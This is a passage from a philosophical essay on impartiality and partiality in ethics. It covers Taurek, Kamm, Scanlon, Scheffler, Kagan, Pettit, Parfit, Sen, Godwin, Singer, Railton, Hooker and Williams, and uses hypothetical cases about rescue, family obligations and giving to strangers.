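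Parfit replied in 1978 that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. I might be allowed to save my own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a third person may save my arm and let the stranger die. So David's permission does not show which outcome is worse, or what an uninvolved owner should do. Parfit also denied that saving the five slights the one. We give equal weight to saving each person, he wrote: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

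The reply about David seems right to me, but the slogan takes for granted that the weights accumulate, which Taurek denied. Frances Kamm's argument for saving the greater number assumes less:

1. Saving A is as good as saving B.
2. Saving both B and C is better than saving B alone.
3. So saving both B and C is better than saving A.

The premises apply anonymity and the Pareto principle, neither of which requires adding up people's interests. Leximin also favours saving more lives, so the argument supports saving more lives without supporting utilitarianism. Taurek can avoid the conclusion by denying premise 1. He thought that saving A is better for A and saving B is better for B, and he saw no further question about which is better overall or whether they are exactly equal.

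Kamm also described a case that makes her argument look too strong. Suppose we can save A, or save B and cure C's sore throat. By the same reasoning we should save B, so the sore throat would decide who lives. Kamm's premises do not explain why saving C's life should break the tie but curing C's sore throat should not. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) argue in *How to count sore throats* that we should toss a coin, because saving B without a toss would force A to give up a 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. They also show that this explanation creates new problem cases for theories of how to combine people's claims.

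### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's theory is impartial without adding up interests or using a veil of ignorance. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. The people agreeing know who they are and want rules that others with the same aim can accept. Anyone may object to a rule on their own behalf, and we compare the objections one at a time.

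In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian has to ask how many people are watching, because enough small disappointments will outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks the number does not matter, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's and the viewers cannot add theirs together.

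The test does not simply favour equality. In the original example, the third person loses 7 if the group chooses (20, 8, 2), while the first person loses 11 if it chooses (9, 9, 9). If only the size of the loss counted, the first person would have the stronger objection. Scanlon also allows how badly off someone would be to count, which probably makes the third person's objection the stronger one. But he offers no formula, so people applying the test must judge for themselves which objections are reasonable.

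Comparing objections one at a time makes it hard to explain why a lifeguard should save the larger group, since each person's objection to drowning is equally strong. Scanlon's answer resembles Kamm's argument. If the lifeguard tosses a coin to decide whether to save A or to save B and C, she acts exactly as she would have if C had not been there, and C can reasonably object to that. Critics reply that C's objection succeeds only in combination with B's, so the argument still seems to add objections together.

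Cases involving lesser harms are even harder. Suppose the lifeguard can save one person from drowning or a thousand people from losing both legs. Many people who side with Jones against the football fans would save the thousand, but each of the thousand has a weaker objection than the drowning person does. Scanlon was willing to consider that harms might combine if they are serious enough to be comparable with the harm on the other side. That would protect both Jones and the thousand, but it requires a line between serious and trivial harms that is difficult to draw.

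## From what is best to what each person ought to do

Suppose people agreed on how to combine everyone's interests, perhaps by adding them up, and could rank all outcomes from best to worst without favouring anybody. The gatherer could not work out from this ranking alone what she ought to do with her fruit. To reach step 4, she also needs the premise that each person ought always to bring about the best outcome they can.

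This premise combines the claim that people may always do what has the best outcome with the claim that they may never do anything else. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (1982) calls the first claim "deeply plausible-sounding" and thinks it largely explains why utilitarianism survives despite its faults. The second claim is harder to accept. If the gatherer eats a fruit that a stranger would have enjoyed slightly more, she has failed to bring about the best outcome, but few people would say she has acted wrongly.

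### One principle, different aims

The principle that each parent ought to put their own child first is universalisable, since it mentions no particular person and applies to every parent. Suppose two gatherers, Anna and Ben, each have a hungry child, and there is one fruit left on the tree. Anna thinks she ought to get it for her daughter. If she is consistent, she also thinks Ben ought to try to get it for his son, and she can't blame him for trying.

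Yet the principle gives Anna and Ben different aims, and they cannot both succeed. Universalisability requires them to accept the same principle, but that principle need not give them a common goal. If they both accepted the promote-the-best premise, they would share a goal and work together to get the fruit to whichever child needed it more.

A partial principle can also have limits and still be universal. Hooker thinks a person should give a benefit to her own child even when a stranger would gain somewhat more, but that it would be wrong to give her mother one more minute of happy life when she could give a stranger another ten years. He admits that many cases in between are unclear. He also follows the philosopher John Cottingham in restricting partiality to a person's own time and money. This excludes a judge deciding a case in favour of her cousin out of partiality, because the verdict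 is not hers to give away.

Sidgwick would reply that a rational being must aim at the good of everyone. Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but in 2023 he asked whether that point of view should "dominate our reasoning in the practical domain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Looking at ourselves from outside is very useful for learning what the world is like, but that leaves open whether it should settle what each of us does.

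A utilitarian might compare Anna's special concern for her daughter to the way nearby objects look bigger than distant ones. We correct for distance when we judge size, so perhaps we should correct for how close people are to us when we decide whom to feed. But someone who misjudges an object's size has a false belief about it, whereas Anna can put her daughter first without any false belief about how hungry Ben's son is.

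### Scheffler's permission

In the lectures published as *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel suggested that people's projects and personal ties give them agent-relative reasons, which can outweigh agent-neutral ones. Shelly Kagan points out a difficulty with this in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). If Anna's reasons to keep her fruit outweigh her reasons to give it to strangers, then giving it away goes against the balance of reasons. But most people think that she may do either, and that giving it away would be admirable.

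Scheffler's theory allows both choices. He proposes that each person may give her own interests up to *M* times as much weight as anyone else's, where *M* is some fixed number. She may then do what she prefers unless some better alternative would spare other people a loss more than *M* times as great as her own sacrifice.

Suppose *M* is 4 and Anna would lose 5 units of well-being by giving up her fruit. If other people would gain 15 units from it, a utilitarian thinks she must give it to them. Scheffler's rule allows her to keep it, because 15 is less than 4 × 5. If they would gain 25, she must give it up. She may also give it up when they would gain only 15, since Scheffler lets people weigh their own interests more heavily without requiring them to. He says the mathematical precision is artificial, but thinks ordinary morality involves rough weightings of this kind.

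He considers and rejects a simpler arrangement, in which people would have to do what is best half the time and could do whatever they liked the other half. This would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would place no limits on the egoist.

The permission to give extra weight to one's own interests is universalisable, since everyone has the same *M*. But it is weaker than the principle that parents *ought* to put their own children first. It allows Anna to feed her daughter before a slightly hungrier child, but it also allows her to feed the other child first. Scheffler suggests that people who take on obligations voluntarily might lose the freedom to neglect them for their own benefit. They could still neglect those obligations for the general good. Someone who thinks Anna owes her daughter more than this needs to explain why she has that duty.

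Scheffler defends the permission by arguing that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal importance. He thinks a moral theory should reflect this fact, and that one reasonable way to do so is not to require people always to do what is best. Kagan replies that consequentialists can reflect it too, by counting it as a serious loss when somebody has to abandon a project. People often fail to promote the general good, but this hardly shows that they needn't, and as Kagan points out, the same reasoning would excuse almost any selfishness. He thinks a better argument might start from the value of commitments and close relationships, though he is not sure that it would succeed.

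### Kagan's rich uncle

Kagan's better-known objection is that the permission would allow people to harm others for their own gain, because it depends on the size of other people's losses and not on how they come about. He gives the example of a person who could kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. A small enough *M* would forbid this, but Kagan notes that most of us think we are not required to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that $10,000 is worth 10 units to a nephew and that death is a loss of 1,000 units to the person who dies. The nephew may keep his money while a stranger dies only if *M* is at least 100, and he may kill his uncle under the same condition, so no value of *M* permits the first and forbids the second.

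This objection is a problem only for those who think the nephew may keep his money. Singer has argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries should give much more to prevent deaths from hunger and disease, so he would probably say that the nephew should pay.

Scheffler answered Kagan in an essay added to a later edition of his book. He argues first that the two choices are not worth the same to the nephew. Killing a relative for money normally brings fear, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so the nephew would gain much less than 10 units. People also tend to mind losing money they already have more than missing out on money they don't. These points hold for most nephews, but Scheffler realises that his argument seems to permit a psychopath to kill, since a psychopath could do it without any of these drawbacks. He replies that having no qualms about a murder does not show that it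 is really good for the murderer. To rely on this reply, he needs a theory of well-being on which getting rich by killing people is bad for someone who enjoys the result and never gets caught.

Scheffler's other replies concern what kinds of act the permission should cover. A world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they failed to save strangers. This is a good reason for a general rule against killing for profit, but it may be only a weak reason against one secret murder, since the harm comes from the practice as a whole. Scheffler also considers rewriting the permission so that nobody may harm others to pursue an end that isn't the best available. He had earlier thought this unstable, because any reason to treat harming people as worse than failing to help them seemed to be a reason to forbid it even when it would be for the best, but he later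 changed his mind. Rules against harming people are easier to teach and obey than requirements to help them, and this might be a good reason to forbid harm for private gain but not harm that makes the outcome better overall.

This version rules out the murder in Kagan's example. But it still allows the nephew to kill his uncle if he would use the inheritance to save five lives and there is no better way to save them.

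### One murder to prevent five

Many people think it is wrong to commit a murder even to prevent five other murders. Suppose that five gunmen are each about to murder an innocent person, and that Carla can stop them only by murdering a sixth. If nothing else is at stake, the outcome is better if she does, because it contains one murder instead of five. A consequentialist who regards murder as bad in itself, apart from the suffering it causes, will still reach this conclusion. On a view that gives everyone the same aims, it makes no difference in itself whether Carla or somebody else is the murderer.

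People who think Carla must not kill reject the claim that she may always do what is best. Scheffler thinks this ban is much harder to justify than the permission to favour oneself. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), he describes an "air of paradox" around such views. If murder is so objectionable, it is puzzling that morality forbids the one act that would lead to fewer murders. The British philosopher Philippa Foot suggested the puzzle arises only for people who assume it always makes sense to ask which state of affairs is better overall, but Scheffler thinks it comes from an everyday idea of rationality that many non-consequentialists share. Someone who wants as little of something as possible normally chooses whatever leads to less of it.

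The philosopher Paul Hurley argued in 2009 that bans like this express their own kind of impartiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts an impersonal form of equal concern for judging which state of affairs is better. For judging whether an act is right, he thinks we need an interpersonal form, which gives each person a claim against everyone else not to interfere with them. The person Carla would murder has this claim against her, and the five have it against the gunmen. If she refuses to kill, the gunmen wrong the five, but she does not. She favours nobody, because she would also have to refuse if any of the five were in the sixth person's place.

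On Hurley's account, Carla's reason not to kill is the claim of the person in front of her, which answers the suspicion that she only wants to keep her own hands clean. The account also removes some of the paradox. If the aim were to minimise violated claims, it would be odd not to kill. But when Anna owes a neighbour money, she is bound to pay that neighbour, and doesn't usually think she should keep the money if this would make two other debtors pay their debts.

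A consequentialist can ask what the six potential victims would want if none of them knew which one Carla would shoot. Each would have a five-in-six chance of dying if she refused and a one-in-six chance if she killed, so they would all want her to kill. It is then unclear whom the ban protects. A defender of the ban can reply, as Harsanyi's critics did about his equal-chance observer, that this argument treats six lives as one person's gamble. The person Carla would shoot has not accepted any gamble, and knows who he is. Both sides are impartial, but they disagree about whether being impartial in action means producing the best result for everyone together or respecting an equal claim that each person holds against every other.

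### Pettit's argument from universalisability

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that universalisability itself favours consequentialism. If he is right, people who accept partial principles are in trouble at step 1. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, makes an argument that we can apply to Anna:

1. Anna judges it right for her to put her daughter first. By universalisability, it is also right for every other parent to put their own child first.
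2. If she judges an act right, she approves of it, and so has a reason to prefer that it happen.
3. So she has a reason to prefer that she put her daughter first, and the same kind of reason to prefer that other parents put their children first.
4. These preferences can conflict. She might be able to persuade a hundred neglectful parents to look after their children, but only by travelling around the country and neglecting her daughter.
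5. Giving priority to the preference about her own conduct, just because it is hers, would go against the spirit of universalisability.
6. So she ought to do whatever leads the most parents to put their own children first, even if she has to neglect her daughter.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not lead to utilitarianism. Anna would be promoting parental care, and she might do so even when this reduces total well-being. Pettit calls this kind of view reflexive consequentialism, and suggests that many people who reject consequentialism may hold it without noticing, because they seldom face a case like the one in premise 4.

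Pettit also describes a way to avoid the conclusion. Whether something is prudent depends on the agent. An investment that is prudent for Anna may be imprudent for Ben, and a burglar's escape can be prudent without giving anyone else a reason to be glad of it. If "right" works in the same way, Anna can say that putting her daughter first is right relative to her, and that Ben's putting his son first is right relative to him. She then applies the same judgement to everyone without acquiring a reason to prefer that Ben succeed.

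Pettit considers this escape consistent but thinks it has a drawback. Moral argument would no longer have to appeal to anything that people value in common. Ben can show Anna only that, in his position, she would have found his act justified. Pettit compares them to patriots from different countries, who understand each other's loyalty but don't share it, and to egoists, who understand one another in the same way.

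Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem without changing the meaning of "right". James Dreier suggests that to approve of promise-keeping is to want to keep one's *own* promises, so judging that Ben ought to keep his gives Anna no reason to want him to. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling express the principle as "each person should ensure that they themselves do it", and deny that this gives anyone a reason to ensure that other people do it. Pettit replies that both proposals have the same effect as treating "right" like "prudent", because judging that someone else has a duty no longer gives Anna a reason to prefer that they fulfil it.

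Gleeson (2005), in *Pettit on consequentialism and universalizability*, objects that the argument relies on a question-begging reading of universalisability's impartiality. This seems to me a fair criticism of premise 5. If Anna gives priority to her own conduct and accepts that Ben may give priority to his, she makes no exception for herself. To condemn her, Pettit has to appeal to the "spirit" of universalisability, which already includes the idea that everyone should have the same aims. Rabinowicz also had to appeal to this spirit to stop Hare's teacher from giving more weight to the actual situation.

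Accepting Pettit's escape may also mean giving up less than he suggests. He accepts that Anna and Ben can agree on whether an act is right relative to Ben. They disagree only about what to aim at, as anyone who believes in agent-relative reasons would expect. But Pettit's comparison with egoists is uncomfortable for such people because, as with Rachels's argument, any defence of Anna here also defends the egoist.

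### Parfit's parents

Derek Parfit's objection is that people who follow partial principles can defeat their own purposes. Suppose that Anna and Ben can't communicate, and that each can either give their own child a benefit worth 5 or give the other's child a benefit worth 8. The table shows what their children receive:

| | Ben helps his own son | Ben helps Anna's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna helps her own daughter** | Daughter 5, son 5 | Daughter 13, son 0 |
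| **Anna helps Ben's son** | Daughter 0, son 13 | Daughter 8, son 8 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna's daughter gets 5 more if Anna helps her. The same is true of Ben and his son. If both parents help their own child, each child gets 5, but if both had helped the other's child, each would have got 8. Each parent has done what was best for their own child, and both children are worse off as a result. Utilitarians avoid this problem because each would choose the benefit worth 8.

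Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are certain to be worse achieved than if no one had. Adams (1989) reports that Parfit held egoism, consequentialism and common-sense morality each to be self-defeating in some way, but thought that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms. Egoists also do badly in such cases, but egoism is a theory about what is rational for one person, whereas a morality is supposed to be something a group can live by together.

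Anna might reply that her aim is to look after her daughter *herself*, which the exchange does not achieve even if her daughter gets more out of it. This is plausible for some of what parents do. A neighbour might be better at reading bedtime stories, but parents who exchanged children every evening would lose much of what makes the reading worthwhile. It is much less plausible for food or medicine, where most parents mainly want the child to have what she needs.

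Parfit proposed a revision to common-sense morality for these cases, which Hammerton (2020) sets out in two parts in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*. First, when following a partial principle is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve each person's aims. Second, each person should actually do this if enough others will, that is, enough that those who cooperate do better for their own children than if nobody had. So if Anna knows that Ben will help her daughter, she should help his son.

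The revised principle is still partial. If Anna knows that Ben will help only his own son, it does not tell her to join him in helping the boy. Utilitarians would, because the total benefit would be 13 rather than 10, even though her daughter would get nothing. Parfit's case therefore gives partial parents a reason to cooperate, but not a reason to stop caring more about their own children.

Cases with many parents are common. A parent who drives her child to school makes that child a little safer but the road more dangerous for everyone else's children. No two parents can solve this by themselves, so it matters how many others will let their children walk.

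Some philosophers, including Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, think common-sense morality doesn't need Parfit's revision because it already has the means to avoid such results. Hammerton notes that Parfit made a significant concession to these critics in *Comments* (1986). But Parfit still held there that special obligations are often collectively self-defeating and need revising. He thought the problem came from the general mistake of considering only what each act does and overlooking what people's acts do together. That seems a sensible diagnosis of the school run, although Frank Jackson has disputed it.

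The 2024 working paper *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* challenges Parfit on different grounds. It argues that morality is sometimes self-defeating in this way whichever moral theory is correct, and that so is every other interesting kind of requirement on what people do. If so, being self-defeating in some cases can't be a decisive objection to partial principles, because their rivals would face the same objection.

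### Outcomes that are better relative to someone

The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed in 1982 that partial principles need not conflict with consequentialism. Consequentialists usually assume that one ranking of outcomes is correct for everybody. Sen suggested that the value of an outcome can depend on who is evaluating it and on their place in it. Each person can then do whatever has the best outcome by the ranking that is correct for them.

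Carla can use this idea to explain why she should not kill. The outcome in which she commits a murder is worse relative to her than the outcome in which other people commit five. A bystander, who isn't a murderer in either outcome, can rank them the other way round, and neither Carla nor the bystander is mistaken. If Carla does what is best relative to her, she will refuse to kill. Similarly, it may be best relative to Anna that her daughter gets the last fruit, and best relative to Ben that his son gets it.

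Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible theory can be rewritten in this way. We take whatever the theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If Ross thinks that Anna should keep a promise although breaking it would do slightly more good, we can say that an outcome in which she breaks it is worse relative to her, by enough to outweigh the extra good. The new theory requires exactly the same acts as the old one.

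Egoism fits this form, because an egoist can rank outcomes by how well he himself does. So the claim that people ought to do what has the best outcome does not by itself rule out egoism, which step 2 was supposed to exclude. Step 4 also requires everybody to act on the *same* ranking, in which everyone's interests have equal weight. Scheffler and Pettit build a common ranking into their definitions of consequentialism, so Sen's view is not consequentialist on those definitions, but this only changes what the view is called. Someone arguing for utilitarianism still has to explain why Carla should be guided by the bystander's ranking and not by her own.

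Critics can object that "better relative to Carla" is obscure. People who call one outcome better than another usually mean that it is better, not that it is better from their own point of view. If the phrase means only that Carla has more reason to bring the outcome about, it is clear enough, but then the ranking describes her duties without explaining them.

Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau argue that the view also runs into a version of Parfit's problem. In their example, Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill and will each murder three children unless somebody treats them. Each has one dose of a drug, which will reduce their own killings by one if they take it, or the other person's by two if they give it away. On this view, each should minimise their own killings, so each should take their own dose, and they will kill two children each. If they had treated each other,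 they would have killed one each, which would have been better relative to both of them, but both would have acted wrongly.

Hammerton replies that Parfit's revision works here too. A defender of Sen's view can say that, in such cases, the outcome in which Charlie and Debbie cooperate is best relative to each of them. This is a small change to a theory whose rankings already vary in complicated ways. But it makes the ranking depend on which acts people think Charlie and Debbie ought to perform, so the two can no longer use the ranking to work out how to act.

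## Whether utilitarianism can make room for family and friends

A utilitarian can argue that Anna usually does the most good by looking after her own daughter. If so, she may not need a ranking of her own, or Scheffler's permission, to put her daughter first. Under step 5, special ties matter only through their effects on the total, but those effects may be large enough to justify most of what parents and friends ordinarily do. William Godwin, who made step 5 notorious, later defended it in roughly this way.

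### Godwin's fire

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English novelist and philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either a chambermaid or François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Telemachus*, but not both. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, because he believed *Telemachus* had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice. He also thought that the chambermaid, if the choice were hers, ought to give up her own life for Fénelon's.

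He then supposed that the chambermaid is the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, and held that this changes nothing. He asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn the decisions of impartial truth. In later editions the chambermaid became a valet, who might be the rescuer's brother or father.

Anarchy Archives' *Of Justice* reproduces the later version of the chapter, in which Godwin answers someone who says that he owes his father for looking after him in infancy. Godwin replies that a kind act deserves esteem because it helped a human being, whoever that was. He argues that two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, since each benefactor would then be both better and worse than the other. This follows only if preferring someone means judging him to be the better person, and Anna and Ben can put their own children first without making that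 judgment.

### Godwin's second thoughts

In 1797 Godwin married Mary Wollstonecraft, the author of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. She died that September after giving birth, leaving him to raise two small girls. In 1800 he listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of his book, and credited David Hume with correcting it.

Godwin explained his new position in 1801 in a reply to Samuel Parr, a clergyman who had attacked him in a sermon. The reply, which Anarchy Archives reproduces, separates the motive of an act from the criterion that makes it virtuous, which is still the general good. But people hardly act without feeling, so Godwin thought that in most cases the motive should be ordinary affection. Affection also tends to lead to the right acts. In many small portions of his time, a man can do more for the people around him than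 for anyone else, and he knows his own child's character and needs best. He need not think about utility while he looks after the child. Godwin still wanted affection to have limits, because a doting parent might let millions perish rather than upset a son for a moment.

Godwin then returned to the fire. He wrote that if a man rushed in to save his father and let Fénelon die, few people would blame him severely, since the feeling that moved him is the source of a great many good acts. He also allowed that someone applying the criterion carefully should weigh the loss of Fénelon against the damage to a habit as useful as filial love, but he did not say which would weigh more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never abandoned the view that the rescuer should save Fénelon. That fits the rest of his reply, where he praises the Roman consul Brutus for putting his own sons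 to death to protect the republic, but his remark about habit leaves the question more open.

### Singer's drowning child

Godwin told Parr that a case like the fire would hardly happen once in an age. But he thought that people hold their money and time in trust for everyone. On his view, if my neighbour needs ten pounds that I can spare, and I could not do more good with it elsewhere, my neighbour has as complete a right to it as if I owed it to him. Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) extended this kind of demand to people on the other side of the world.

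Singer wrote in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal needed an estimated £464 million a year to stay alive and had received about £65 million. He proposed that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, though it will muddy their clothes. Singer thought it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles, or how many others could help. If everyone gave £5 there would be enough, but since most people will give nothing, a person who gives more than £5 prevents more suffering.

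Taken strictly, the principle requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent. A child at home then counts for no more than a child in a refugee camp. Choices like Godwin's also become common because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone with money to spare is always choosing who lives.

But the principle alone does not commit anyone to step 5. Singer explains that "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" includes doing something that is wrong in itself. A mother who thinks it wrong in itself to neglect her daughter for a stranger can accept the principle and still put her daughter first. Utilitarians cannot make this exception, because they judge neglect only by its results.

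Many people reply that nobody could live like this. The philosopher James Griffin argued that partiality is so deep in human nature that some sacrifices are beyond the will of a normal person, and that morality cannot require what people cannot do. Singer thought that people's limits depend a great deal on what those around them do and expect. A proposal to give away half of a large income will sound absurd where giving 5 per cent counts as very generous, but it might sound modest elsewhere. He is probably right about money, but different expectations are less likely to make parents care as much about strangers' children as about their own.

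Michael Smith, in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a more ordinary choice, in which Bloggs gives $100 to his child although a stranger would have gained slightly more from it. Smith thinks the best form of the objection borrows Parfit's idea of a self-defeating theory. If many people always tried to do what is best overall, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would probably end up worse off. Utilitarians can accept this and conclude that people should not always *try* to do what is best. Most modern defences of utilitarianism on this point are versions of that reply.

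### Why it can be best to help a few people

Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) starts from the fact that people have to act without knowing what will happen. On his view, a person ought to do what has the greatest *expected* value, given how likely she thinks each result is. People can usually predict how their actions will affect a small group they know well much better than how they will affect strangers. Jackson compares two ways to police a football crowd. Officers could roam looking for trouble anywhere, or each could take charge of one section. The second plan often works better, because officers get to know their own section and do not all run to the same place. It does not imply that the people in an officer's section matter more than anyone else.

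Suppose Anna has one free evening and a little money. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and a stranger's child has the same weight in them as Anna's daughter.

| What Anna could do | Gain if it works | Chance that it works | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her daughter with reading | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Help a stranger's child with reading, guessing what he needs | 12 | 50% | 6 |
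| Help the same child, with advice from his teacher | 12 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Pay for a stranger's child to have malaria treatment | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

If Anna has to guess what the stranger's child needs, she should help her daughter, even though the other child would gain more from the right help. She knows that her daughter confuses certain letters and gives up if anyone hurries her. But if Anna learns what the other child needs by talking to his teacher, she should help him instead. Her daughter's feelings may change the answer again. If the girl would be hurt to see her mother spend the evening on somebody else, and this hurt counts for 2, then the total at stake for her is 11 and Anna should stay at home.

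None of this changes the case of the child with malaria. He should come first even if the treatment had only a 2 per cent chance of working, because its expected gain would still be 20. Similarly, a police commander would move officers out of a quiet section if people were being crushed in another.

Singer had already granted in 1972 that if we can judge the needs of people near us better, this is a reason to help them first. He thought that relief organisations had mostly removed this reason, since their observers can direct aid to a refugee almost as well as we could help someone on our own block. In *Outsiders* (2004), he still allows that distance can make us less certain that our help will arrive and do any good. So Jackson's argument supports some kinds of partiality much better than others. It works well for reading with a child, which depends on knowing her, but badly for spending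 money on her, because money can buy medicine for a child whom Anna will never meet.

### Juan and Linda

The American philosopher Peter Railton defended close relationships in a different way in a 1984 article. He distinguished two beliefs a consequentialist might hold. One is that people should decide what to do by trying to work out which act would be best. The other is that the right act is the best one, however people choose it. Like Godwin's criterion, the second belief does not specify what people should think about while acting. If constant calculation makes people worse at loving and helping each other, someone who holds the second belief has a reason to calculate less.

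Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who needed them most. He adds that people can't always put their family first, but those who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan does not usually act in order to do what is best, but he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible.

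Railton imagines a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and visit each other every other week. One week Linda sounds low, so Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. He could have sent the fare to a charity to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton supposes that this would have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and the strain on the marriage. The trip is therefore wrong by the consequentialist criterion. But a man who could easily have stayed at home might love Linda less and do less good over his life. Railton concludes that Juan may have the character he ought to have, although it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

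This is consistent, but less reassuring than it first appears. Juan's character is the best available only if nobody could both love as he does and give away much more. Plenty of people with happy marriages take fewer trips and give more to charity than he does. Railton's argument is a good case against trying to do without love, but a weaker case for spending as much on loved ones as people in rich countries usually do.

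### Rules that an impartial judge would choose

Hare reached a similar position by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people rely on fairly simple principles and on the feelings that go with them, such as loyalty to friends and shame at breaking a promise. At the critical level, they use the method that he thought leads to utilitarianism, mainly to choose which everyday principles to teach and to settle conflicts between them. An archangel could think at the critical level all the time, but human beings are short of time and information and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best, so they usually do more good by sticking to principles they have learned. Hare thought that if mothers cared equally for all the children in the world, the responsibility would be spread so thinly that children would be worse cared for.

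Hooker goes further with his rule-consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. He thinks these rules would require limited partiality towards friends and family. Someone who skipped every meeting with friends to raise money for the very poor might do far more good each time, but would soon have no friends. Teaching complete impartiality would also take great effort, because children in every generation would be born partial and would have to unlearn it.

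On Railton's view, Juan's extra trip is a wrong act by a man of good character, whereas Hooker can say that the act is permissible because it falls within the partiality that the best rules allow. To say this, Hooker has to give up step 4 as a principle for judging acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rule-consequentialism gives different people different aims, since each person has to keep the rules themselves rather than bring about as much rule-keeping as possible.

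Critics ask why anyone who cares about results should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* Hooker holds that if two theories fit our convictions about good rules equally well, the better one is the one that also justifies those rules impartially. He argues for his theory on this basis, not from a duty to do as much good as possible. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes beliefs about what we owe our families part of the evidence for his theory. Someone who distrusts those beliefs, as Singer does, has little reason to prefer it to ordinary utilitarianism.

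Cottingham worries that people who judge rules impartially will start to make everyday decisions in the same way. Hooker replies that very few people neglect those close to them out of concern for strangers, while selfishness is widespread. This deals with the practical danger, but it doesn't explain why a person who has seen the impartial justification should stop thinking about it when her daughter and a stranger both need her.

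### One thought too many

In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. The legal scholar Charles Fried had offered a justification for saving her. Williams objected that a man who relies on such a justification has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would think only that she was his wife, and not also that a man is permitted to save his wife in such situations.

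The American philosopher Michael Stocker made a related complaint in the same year. His essay appears in French in a special issue of *Les ateliers de l'éthique* on friendship, introduced by Christine Tappolet (2008). Stocker thought that in a good life people's motives match their reasons, and that modern moral theories make this impossible. In his best-known example, a patient is delighted when a friend visits him in hospital, until he realises that the friend came only out of a sense of duty. The visit would have been just as disappointing if the friend had come to maximise happiness.

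Godwin's distinction between motive and criterion answers part of Williams's objection. The husband should dive in without deliberating, and a utilitarian can want people to be like that, because a man who stops to check what morality permits will save fewer people and make a worse husband. But the objection also applies the next day, when there is time to reflect. Suppose the wife asks why it was right to save her, and her husband says that the world goes better when men are disposed to save their wives. This may be true, but it seems the wrong answer to her question. A utilitarian can reply that explaining why an act is right is different from expressing love, just as a doctor who understands the chemistry of grief need not mention it at a funeral. The comparison is limited, however, because the utilitarian explanation competes with the husband's reason in a way that the chemistry does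 not compete with the doctor's reasons for being sad. It implies that her being his wife does not matter in itself.

### Integrity

Williams had raised a broader charge in 1973. He described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian seems bound to say that George should accept, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians must find it.

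Williams objected to what utilitarianism treats as relevant. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects him to set it aside whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall, even when that depends on what other people, such as the captain, have decided to do. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions that his actions come from. In a later passage that Tappolet quotes, Williams added that it can be unreasonable to ask someone to give up, for the sake of the impartial good, what gives him an interest in being part of the world at all. This leaves open whether such commitments justify partiality in their own right.

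In a 2000 reply to Williams, Elizabeth Ashford argued that integrity cannot just mean being true to whatever one cares about most, since a contented slave owner might manage that. It also requires that a person's view of herself as morally decent not depend on mistakes about the facts or about what she owes others. If millions of people are in desperate need and she could easily help, a comfortable life built around her own projects may already lack integrity, even if she does not notice. Ashford traced the conflict between integrity and morality to the state of the world. She thought that any plausible theory that takes each person's vital interests seriously, including Scanlon's, will make heavy demands while so many people are so badly off.

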